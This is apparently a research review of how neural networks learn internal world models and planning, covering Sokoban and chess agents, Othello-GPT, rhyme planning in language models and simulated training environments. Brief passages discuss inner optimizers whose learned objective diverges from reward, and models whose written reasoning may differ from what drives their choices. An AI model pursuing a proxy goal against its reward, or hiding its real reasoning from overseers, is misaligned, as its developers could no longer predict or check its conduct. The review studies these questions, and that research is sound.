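To check the labels, they erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

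Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover pushes between ten and fifty steps away. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes its value to the short-term channel.

The rules that connect these channels, known as kernels, build the plan. The following sketch of the rule for the "right" channel leaves out the LSTM's gates and most of the turns:

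R(i, j) ← f[ R(i, j) + a·R(i, j−1) + a·R(i, j+1) + b·D(i−1, j) − c·D(i, j) + E(i, j) ]

R(i, j) is the strength of "push right" on the square in row i and column j, and D is the same for "push down". The terms work as follows:

- **a·R(i, j−1)** extends a plan forward. A box pushed right from the square to the left will arrive here, and can keep going.
- **a·R(i, j+1)** extends a plan backward. If the plan needs a box on the square to the right, a push from here would bring it there.
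- **b·D(i−1, j)** makes a turn. A box pushed down from above arrives here and could go right next. Since b is smaller than a, plans go straight where they can.
- **c·D(i, j)** makes rival directions on the same square suppress each other.
- **E(i, j)** comes from the visible board. It starts paths beside boxes and targets, and is negative where a path has to stop, as at a wall.

The function f keeps the values within limits. The forward terms encode the fact that a push to the right moves a Sokoban box one column to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model, which represents how actions change the world. The network was never trained to predict where a box would go.

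### One plan, square by square

The example below simplifies a level from the paper that has two equally good routes. The room has four columns, A to D, and four rows, numbered from the top, and is surrounded by walls. A box stands on B2 and the target is D4. The player can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

| Stage | "Down" is active on | "Right" is active on |
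|---|---|---|
| 1. The board starts the paths | B2, D3 | B2, C4 |
| 2. The paths grow by one square | B2, B3, D2, D3 | B2, C2, B4, C4 |
| 3. One route wins at the box | B2, B3 | B4, C4 |

At stage 1, the network marks both possible pushes at the box. It also marks the two pushes that would put a box on the target, down from D3 and right from C4.

At stage 2, "down" on B2 spreads forward to B3, because the push would move the box there. "Right" on C4 spreads backward to B4. The two paths now meet, because a push down from B3 would move the box to B4, where the plan already contains a push to the right. The other route joins up the same way, through C2 and D2.

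Both routes start on B2, and the box can't go two ways at once. At stage 3, the two directions suppress each other there. In the trained network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie in its favor. The loss of "right" on B2 then spreads along the rest of that route and removes it. In the level from the paper, one direction had prevailed at the box by the end of the network's second time step.

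The network then has to turn the winning plan into a move. To push the box down from B2, the agent must stand on B1, so the channels for the agent's path copy the box's arrow one square higher. They then extend a path from the agent to that square. A few other channels pick out the arrow under the agent, which becomes its next action. Once the box has moved, the new view of the board cancels the arrow the agent has just used.

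### Dead ends and detours

The same kernels let the network abandon a bad route. In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the pull to go straight is stronger than the pull to turn. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path to the junction and weakened the straight direction there. The alternative branch then grew and met the path coming from the box.

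When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack and instead planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the fading part in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions, such as breaking ties.

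The network therefore generates routes, discards those that fail and acts on what is left. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a real example of the inner optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described as a hypothetical in 2019. The network clearly searches, but the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires is harder to identify, because it consists of positive values that spread from targets and negative values that spread from obstacles.

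It also differs from the reward. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so the agent should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. But nothing in the path channels measures a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes because paths grow about one square per update, so a short one tends to connect first. The researchers started the network with two unfinished plans, a route of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one.

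This is a small, harmless example of how Turner's argument about AlphaZero suggests a learned planner would behave. The network evaluates plans by a standard that matched reward during training but no longer matches it in a situation that never arose in training.

### Larger boards and other training runs

The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards. On much larger boards, its plans fade out after 10 to 15 squares, before the two ends can meet. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels that maintain the plan, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text, but in the appendix they report that 1.2 was enough and show the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, they repaired a planner that nobody had written by changing the part they had identified as too weak, which is a demanding test of their explanation.

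They also examined four more networks trained from different random weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extend plans in both directions, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the main network, that competition developed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. So with this design and this game, training regularly produces such a planner.

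The account doesn't explain how the network determines when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### How much of a simulator is it?

For a single box, the forward kernels do what a simulator does. Given a box on B2 and a push down, they produce activity on B3, and from there on B4. The network applies them repeatedly to pushes the agent hasn't made and may never make. This goes well beyond the agent of Freeman and colleagues, which only tracked the moves it was actually making.

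But the Sokoban network keeps all its planned pushes on one map, with only a rough separation between sooner and later, and doesn't appear to produce whole future boards. A program that simulated the game would produce a new board after each push, so it could detect when moving one box opens a path for another. The network also does half its planning backward from the target, which isn't simulation in the ordinary sense. It has a partial simulator that is good for tracing where a box can go, and its planner needs little more than that.

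### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a word, so its attention heads, the components that copy information between words in a language model, copy information between squares.

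The researchers used about 22,000 chess puzzles that the network solves but that are hard for a weaker one. Each puzzle has a single best line of three moves, with the player making the first and third and the opponent making the second. The researchers looked for the third move in the network's activity before the first move was played, and found it in three ways.

In one test, the researchers altered a puzzle slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer won. They then copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered puzzle into the original and measured how far its preference for the right move fell. In the middle layers, the preference fell far more when they copied the activity for the square where the third move would land than for most other squares, although no piece was going there for another two moves.

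The network also has attention heads that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves. One head copies it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated these tests on puzzles that the network ultimately gets wrong. The important head has 4,096 entries for each position, one for every pair of squares. Zeroing only the entry that links the third move to the first cut the odds of the right move by more than three quarters in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In 62 per cent of them, that entry mattered more than the other 4,095 put together. In one puzzle, the right move's probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

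### How far ahead, and how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how much further ahead the same network looks. Using probes, Cruz could still find the fifth move and, much less reliably, the seventh, which is the player's fourth. The attention head that brings information back from the third move does the same for the fifth, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Which heads matter depends on the type of position, and some matter mainly when a checkmate is near.

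Planning also requires comparing alternatives. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines that the network favoured about equally. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to start the other line. A network that only recognised good first moves would not be expected to react this way.

The evidence is weakest for the opponent's replies. Probes can find them, but swapping the activity on their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares were distinct from the player's own. A search that left out replies would play terrible chess, so the network may handle them in a more spread-out form that these methods miss. It may also have learned that a first move, a typical reply and a follow-up go together, without working out the position after each. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning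 from sophisticated pattern matching.

In the Sokoban network, researchers can follow a plan from square to square and find the rule that extends it. Nobody has produced a similar account for chess. The chess results show that the network represents future moves and uses them, but not that it finds those moves by running a model of chess forward.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A planner inside a network doesn't always control what the network does. For each layer, Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that the chess network would choose if its computation stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but a different move ranked first at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

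The look-ahead still worked in these positions. But 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet, safe one. The researchers suspected its last layers had learned a general preference for safety. When they adjusted the activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had found and then lost.

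The training signal didn't cause this error. When the researchers ran Leela's own search on these puzzles, it gave 93 per cent of its visits to the right move, so training would have favoured that move if the positions had come up. The network applied a habit that worked well in ordinary games to positions where it didn't fit. Anyone predicting what a system with an accidental planner will do would therefore have to study its habits as well as its plans.

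The chess network is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network about what ordinary training produces. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, whereas the chess network learned to copy the results of Leela's tree search, and some internal look-ahead may be the best way to reproduce those results.

### The LSTM challenge

Byrnes had asked whether training could make a plain LSTM do something equivalent to tree search, and how inefficient the result would be. The Sokoban network is a partial answer, since it is a relative of the LSTM and learned something like search from reward alone.

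The DRC learned to plan by updating every square from its neighbours at the same time, which is the operation its architecture naturally performs. This isn't tree search, for which Byrnes thought an LSTM had the wrong operations, and that may be why it works. An estimate of how badly a network would run a human-designed search may therefore be a poor guide to how much computation its own learned search would need.

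On the hardest set of levels, the learned planner was much faster than a hand-written search but solved fewer levels. Guez and colleagues found that a nine-layer version of the planner solved 80 per cent in less than 48 minutes. A powerful hand-written tree search, guided by a small DRC, solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours, more than 12 times as long.

The flat LSTM, which is closer to what Byrnes had in mind, did much worse than the DRC. It also had three layers run three times, but without the grid it solved 74 per cent of levels, compared with the DRC's 99. After 20 million steps it solved 5 per cent, when the DRC already solved 80. A smaller flat LSTM gained nothing from extra thinking time. These papers include no test for a plan inside a flat LSTM, so it could contain a weak planner that went undetected, but its behaviour gives no sign of one. The present evidence is consistent with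 Byrnes's doubt about the plain LSTM but contradicts his wider suggestion that networks lack suitable operations for search.

The network's grid suits Sokoban unusually well, because a push changes only neighbouring squares, and the kernels can reach only those squares in one update. Guez and colleagues regard the grid as a weak, common assumption, and image networks do share it. But a network that managed a company's email would have no ready-made map on which to lay out its plans.

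Bush and colleagues began to test less favourable cases. A DRC with nine layers and only one round of computation per move showed similar signs of planning, as did a ResNet, which has no memory. The ResNet seems to refine its plan from layer to layer, working out the boxes' routes before the agent's. Both networks still had a grid that matched the board.

They also trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze. Probes found little trace of a route for the whole level but found one for the next 16 steps, and the agent often revised large parts of it. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they didn't test whether changing the route changes the agent's behaviour. They leave open "whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

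### Plans that leave no lesson

None of these experiments shows a network learning from what it imagines, and Bush and colleagues deliberately left such learning out of their definition of planning. The Sokoban network keeps its plan in memory from one move to the next and corrects the plan when part of it fails, much like the agent in the borderline case that works out ten moves and then makes them. To learn from an imagined route, the network would have to learn something more general from it. For example, after reaching a dead end in the imagined route, it might avoid similar corridors elsewhere in the level. Researchers could test for this by giving the network thinking time near one such corridor and measuring whether it plans better around the next, but these papers don't report such a test.

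The chess network couldn't pass such a test. It takes a single position as input, computes through its 15 layers once and outputs a move. It has no memory, so if the same position comes up a minute later, it has to compute the third move again.

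## Language models: world models and planning as by-products of text prediction

The chess network starts from scratch with each position. A language model also makes one pass through its layers for each token (a word or part of a word), but it then adds that token to its input and computes the next one from the longer text, so the text it has written can serve as memory. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This objective does not explicitly include building a world model or planning.

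### Why predicting text rewards a model of its source

Training reduces the average of

−log₂ p(next token | text so far)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text records a board game with 60 playable squares, and the players choose at random among about ten legal moves. A model that has learned only the names of the squares gives the right one a probability of 1/60, for a loss of 5.9 bits. A model that keeps track of the board can give it 1/10, for a loss of 3.3 bits. Gradient descent therefore favours tracking the board, even though the board never appears in the text. In the same way, a model will predict the output of a computer program better if it can work out what the program does.

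This pressure to model the world is only as strong as the resulting improvement in prediction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds a thousand discs, a program that names columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. The program has no information about the board, and tracking the board would improve its predictions only when a column was full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence of a world model.

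### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer. In Othello, each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can change discs on the far side of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "C5, D6", without the board or the rules.

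The trained network's top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. The second network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the test included those games.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board in the network's activity. Their best probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this board, they altered its activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked the network's moves against the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, and would have averaged 2.68 if it had ignored the change. The method worked equally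 well on boards that can't arise in legal play.

These probes had a hidden layer, and linear probes did badly, so the hidden layer might have computed part of the board state instead of reading it from the network. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network, which predicts moves for both players, records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With those labels, linear probes are more than 99 per cent accurate from the fourth layer on, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) also controlled the network's moves by adding vectors to its activations, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

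Othello-GPT therefore does well on the test that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, at least for the colours of the discs. Whether a square is empty doesn't count as learned, because a linear function can compute it from the list of moves. The network also uses brittle rules of thumb, so its world model doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

The network's world model represents the current board. Nanda points out that a transformer has to compute the board for every point in the game in parallel, in about five layers, rather than updating it one move at a time within a single pass. These experiments don't show the network computing the board that would follow a possible move.

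### A weaker board in the model of expert play

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on championship Othello games to predict strong players' moves. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probe misjudged 9.4 per cent of squares. Nanda describes this network as having a "much worse world model".

Training on good play plausibly has this effect because strong players never visit most of the positions that random play reaches, and because a network that predicts or chooses only good moves can ignore details that don't affect them. The same freedom to ignore details lets MuZero's model merge situations with equal values. As an extreme example, if Othello had a button that won the game at once, a perfect player would need to know about the button but not the discs.

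But the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. The championship network had about 112,000 training games, less than 1 per cent of the other network's total. It also learned to imitate experts and never received a reward for winning. The result is good evidence that a network can predict expert moves with a less complete internal representation of the board, but only weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would do with the same amount of data.

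### A map of Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues ran a stricter test of world models by training transformers on taxi routes. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N, NW, E". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data contained only the routes. Some transformers were trained on shortest routes, some on slightly varied shortest routes, and others on random walks.

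The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. The researchers then took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination, and tested whether the networks accepted the same continuations for both, since any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

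The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They tested the shortest-path network on detours by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced about one turn in a hundred, the network completed only 66 per cent of its routes. When they replaced one in ten, it completed 6 per cent.

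The strongest reply is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026), which examined the internal activity of the same kind of network and found a map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections in the random-walk network, the researchers could identify the taxi's position from this activity at least 90 per cent of the time. They also changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half the trials.

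To look for streets, researchers set the network's encoded position to an intersection and gave it a turn to make. For 76.6 per cent of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other. The network therefore holds information about where actions lead as well as about the present state.

If the map is good, something else must cause the bad routes. The network packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the network may act as if it were somewhere else. Strengthening that signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With frequent detours, the same change raised success only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so a weak position signal explains only some of the failures.

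The networks trained on shortest routes are much less impressive inside:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersections predicted by a probe | Rides with no illegal turn | Success with frequent detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

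The 2024 criticism therefore still holds for two of the three kinds of training. It was wrong to infer from the random-walk network's incoherent routes that its internal map was incoherent too, and this mistake shows the risk of judging any world model by behaviour alone. But the network that was best at finding short routes had hardly any map. As in Othello, varied and partly aimless experience produced a much fuller world model than examples of good performance did.

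Beckmann and colleagues also found how the random-walk network chooses a turn. One mechanism favours legal turns, and another, which they call a goal compass, favours turns towards the destination. Removing the compass leaves the turns legal but makes distant destinations very hard to reach. As the network writes a route, the position it encodes moves along the map, so in a sense it runs a simulator of the journey. Following the compass isn't planning, though, because the network doesn't need to compare routes.

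### Orbits without gravity

A network can also learn a world model that predicts well but differs from the one people expected. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces, which a network that already represents masses and distances should learn easily. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems.

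They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to output the board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Networks seem to group positions by what can happen next, which is all that their training requires. This grouping doesn't rule out a detailed map. The random-walk taxi network also places intersections with the same legal turns close together, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this helps when it mistakes one intersection for another, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

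Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with gravity to the way the planets' positions were written. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to discover for itself which were neighbours. When they used ordinary numbers and added noise during training, the result depended on how much of the orbit the network could see:

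- With the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. It could predict by continuing the curve, as Kepler might have done.
- With only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton's laws require.

The first network made better long-range predictions, so training gave no advantage to Newton's account when the data allowed Kepler's. The difference would matter for planning. If a rocket nudged the planet, a network that fits ellipses to past positions would make errors because it still relied on the old orbit, while one that computes forces could start from the new position and speed. A model learned as a by-product of prediction may therefore be excellent at predicting what usually happens but poor at predicting what would happen if somebody intervened. However, the evidence here comes from linear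 probes, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the represented force changes the prediction.

The theorems on general agents avoid this problem by requiring success at many goals that depend on the effects of actions. Text prediction does not directly require this, although text contains many accounts of what people did and what happened next.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

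The clearest early evidence of planning inside a language model came from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, a couplet begins with a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model completes the rhyme by comparing his hunger to that of a starving "rabbit".

The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The earlier words changed to suit the new ending, so the feature did more than predict the last word.

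Even in that study, features for planned words appeared in only about half the poems. Later researchers have disagreed about how common such planning is, partly because they used different tests. *What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence that the model represents a future word or rhyme and that this representation affects the words leading up to it. It reports evidence of both in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In its tests, adding a vector to the model's activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme in the second.

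Adding a rhyme at the line break shows that the model can use information placed there, but not that it normally puts such information there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this with three families of open models. Probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But swapping activity between poems showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information.

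*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) failed to reproduce the Claude result in small open models. Across 8,640 lines, changing features at the line break did not change the rhyme. The change was strong enough to control the next token, but its effect faded before the end of the line. The same change did redirect the rhyme when the researchers applied it just before the model wrote the rhyming word. They do not claim to have refuted the original finding. Planning might begin at some size between their models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, or take a form that their features can't detect.

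*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that make that word fit. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large models rarely plan far ahead.

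There is therefore good evidence for short-range planning, but only weak evidence that a typical language model plans a whole line in advance. Choosing a rhyme also doesn't require much of a simulator, because the model selects an ending and finds words that lead to it, much as the Sokoban network extends a path backward from a target. None of these experiments shows the model composing several complete lines internally and comparing them.

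### Planning on paper

Language models can also plan in the text they write before answering. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its working can use thousands of passes and read the results of earlier ones. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to make search easier.

Training can encourage this without describing it. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which includes a model called R1-Zero. Starting from a model trained on text, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program gave each a reward r, mainly for a correct final answer. The training algorithm then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

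A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

The algorithm made every token in a solution more likely if A was positive and less likely if A was negative. If two of eight solutions are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, A is about 1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If one of the right solutions contains a mistake, the word "wait" and a second attempt, the algorithm reinforces all three, although nobody gave a reward for changing course.

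During training, R1-Zero began to write much longer solutions, go back over earlier steps more often and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that rewarding final answers can increase planning-like behaviour in a system whose code contains no search. Current models reason for longer and solve much harder problems.

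### How much was there before the reward

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model already wrote passages in which it corrected itself before any reinforcement learning. This is unsurprising, since people write down their false starts in worked solutions and online discussions. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a system trained to predict people might acquire planning mechanisms and reuse them, and the model's self-correction looks like an example.

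Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much a model's initial habits affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to two open models of similar size, from the Qwen and Llama families, on a number game with puzzles such as making 30 from 4, 6 and 9. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked, improved much more. Llama caught up after the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. So the habits themselves mattered, and reinforcement learning was much better at strengthening existing habits than at creating new ones.

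Researchers disagree over whether reinforcement learning ever adds new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem, because a model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred. With enough attempts, the original models solved more of the problems than the versions trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer and found tasks that only the trained model could solve, so the earlier result may be partly due to short training.

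Better scores after reinforcement learning don't always mean better planning either. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) trained a language model to reason about chess. After learning by imitation alone, the model proposed a legal move 38 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised this to 52 per cent, and false claims of checkmate fell from 28 to zero. A version that reasoned in its internal activity instead of in words improved from 48 to 61 per cent after reinforcement learning. But every version matched Stockfish's top choice only 9 or 10 per cent of the time. This measure is strict because several moves may be equally good, but the results give no sign that the model had learned to look ahead better.

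### When a written "if" is a simulation

Suppose a model writes that if it takes a pawn, Black will give check and win a rook, so it will move a knight instead. The sentence has the form of planning. But the model could have chosen the knight first and then produced the kind of explanation that chess books contain. The words alone can't settle this, but changing the situation can:

- If somebody moves a piece so that the check is impossible, the prediction should change. Otherwise, it doesn't come from a model of the position.
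- If somebody edits the text to say that Black has no good reply, the model should be more willing to take the pawn. Otherwise, the imagined outcome didn't affect the choice.
- If the model continues the line, its next prediction should fit the board after the exchange. Otherwise, it isn't running its world model forward.

A passage that passes all these tests counts as a simulation here, whether the network represents the imagined board in its internal activity or writes it out. In the number game, a model might write "4 + 6 = 10, 10 × 9 = 90, too big", then try 4 × 9 − 6. The text stores each intermediate result, and the network computes the next one. Together they generate possible sequences of actions, compute the outcomes and choose between them. This is planning with an unusually simple simulator, and nobody had to program the search procedure.

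Arithmetic is an easy case because a few written numbers contain the whole state. In chess or a negotiation, the text leaves out much of the state, so the network has to keep track of it. The false checkmates in the chess experiment show that a model can make a confident prediction about a position without representing it accurately.

A simulation that a language model writes out is accidental in a narrower sense than an internal one. Developers may not have programmed either, but they can read the written one and know it is there. They lose this advantage if the model reasons in its internal activity instead, or if the reasons it writes differ from those that determine its choice.

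### Learning from cases the model makes up

A model that tries out two plans in writing and picks the better one is planning, but it learns from them only if they also help it with later cases. For example, a language model that has been told the rules of a new card game could invent a few hands before the first real one, play them out in writing and find that leading with a high card usually loses. If it then played real hands better because of this, it would have learned from a simulator without any change to its weights.

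This needs no new kind of memory, because the model can read its own notes while they remain in its context, the text it can use as input. Language models already learn from real examples in their context, as GPT-3 did. It is unclear whether they can also learn from examples they generate themselves, since these contain no outside information.

Language models can in principle learn from their own simulations, because working out the consequences of known rules can reveal something that the rules don't state. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest direct test. It asked models to produce and solve related problems before solving the real one. On mathematics and programming tasks, this worked better than asking for step-by-step reasoning, and often better than giving the models worked examples written by people.

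The experiment shows that cases a model makes up can help it within a single context, but not that a model can come to learn from a simulator by accident. The researchers told the models to make up the cases. The cases may also have helped by prompting the model to recall a relevant method it had already learned from text, in which case it learned nothing new from their outcomes.

A better test would copy the control that Jensen and colleagues used with their maze agent, which improved much less when they withheld the results of its imagined moves. Researchers could let a model play out imagined practice hands of an unfamiliar card game, then replace the outcomes with false ones before dealing a real hand. If the model then played worse, the outcomes must have mattered. To show that the model came to learn this way by accident, they would also have to let it choose whether to practise and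 reward it only for the real hands.

Even a correct lesson may not change what a model does. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a representation from what they read in context and then fail to use it in a task that requires it. A model could therefore write down, after its practice hands, that it should stop leading with high cards, and still lead with them.

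Lessons in context also disappear when the context ends, unless the model saves them in notes. Changes to the weights last longer, and reinforcement learning on written reasoning can store the conclusions of successful planning there, as it could for a planner inside a game-playing network. But the reward comes from checking the model's actual answer, so an imagined outcome that leads to a wrong answer is not rewarded, however good it seemed. The imagined outcomes themselves change the weights only if somebody trains the model on model-generated experience, which developers now do on purpose.

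## Current training pipelines in which a language model simulates the world

Developers who want a language model to manage calendars or search the web need somewhere for it to practise. Real services are expensive to connect in large numbers and hold private data, and mistakes made in them may be impossible to undo. A language model can stand in for a service by writing what the service would have returned.

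Suppose an agent has to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday in a calendar that doesn't exist. One round of training might go like this:

1. The agent writes a tool call that asks for the week's events.
2. The simulator, a language model with the starting details in its prompt, makes up a list of events.
3. The agent deletes the Tuesday meeting and tries to create one on Thursday. The simulator replies that the room is taken.
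4. The run ends with no meeting at all. A judge, often another language model with a checklist, marks it as a failure.
5. The training algorithm changes the agent's weights so that it becomes less likely to delete a meeting before it has found a new slot.

At each turn the simulator computes

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

where c is its prompt, o and a are the observations and actions so far, and ô is the invented reply. The agent's behaviour changes because of something that happened only in the simulator's text, so this is learning from simulated experience, as in Dreamer. The simulator is internal only if the agent's own network writes the calendar's replies.

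*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) showed that language models can simulate an environment's replies realistically without any data from the real environment. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), agents trained only on synthetic experience did about as well as agents trained in the real environments with standard reinforcement learning.

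### Invented tools and users in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes a large pipeline of this kind in its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools and gave each task a list of success criteria.

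In Kimi K2's training pipeline, language models play users with varied personalities, while a tool simulator answers the agents' calls. The simulator tracks what each call changes and, by design, includes some failures. A judge discards the runs that don't meet the criteria, and Kimi K2 learns to imitate the rest.

Moonshot calls its tool simulator "functionally equivalent to a world model", but only in a parenthesis in a section about synthesising data for supervised fine-tuning, so someone looking for model-based reinforcement learning could easily miss it. The simulated outcomes still determine which actions the network learns. Moonshot also runs real code for programming tasks because it recognises that the simulation is imperfect. It credits the simulated and real data together with significant improvements in tool use, so it is unclear how much the simulated runs contributed.

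### Searching a web that doesn't exist

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba presents language models trained specifically as simulators. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, search engines, phones and other environments. The team then trained separate agents inside the larger simulator.

How much the agent improved depended heavily on the quality of the simulator. After practice in 4,000 simulated office and computing environments, its score on one benchmark rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model served as the simulator instead, the score was 47.8, even though that model could write plausible replies.

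Even the specialised simulator needed detailed instructions when it stood in for software tools. These described the hidden state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, and specified which errors to introduce.

| Agent's practice | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without these instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with these instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

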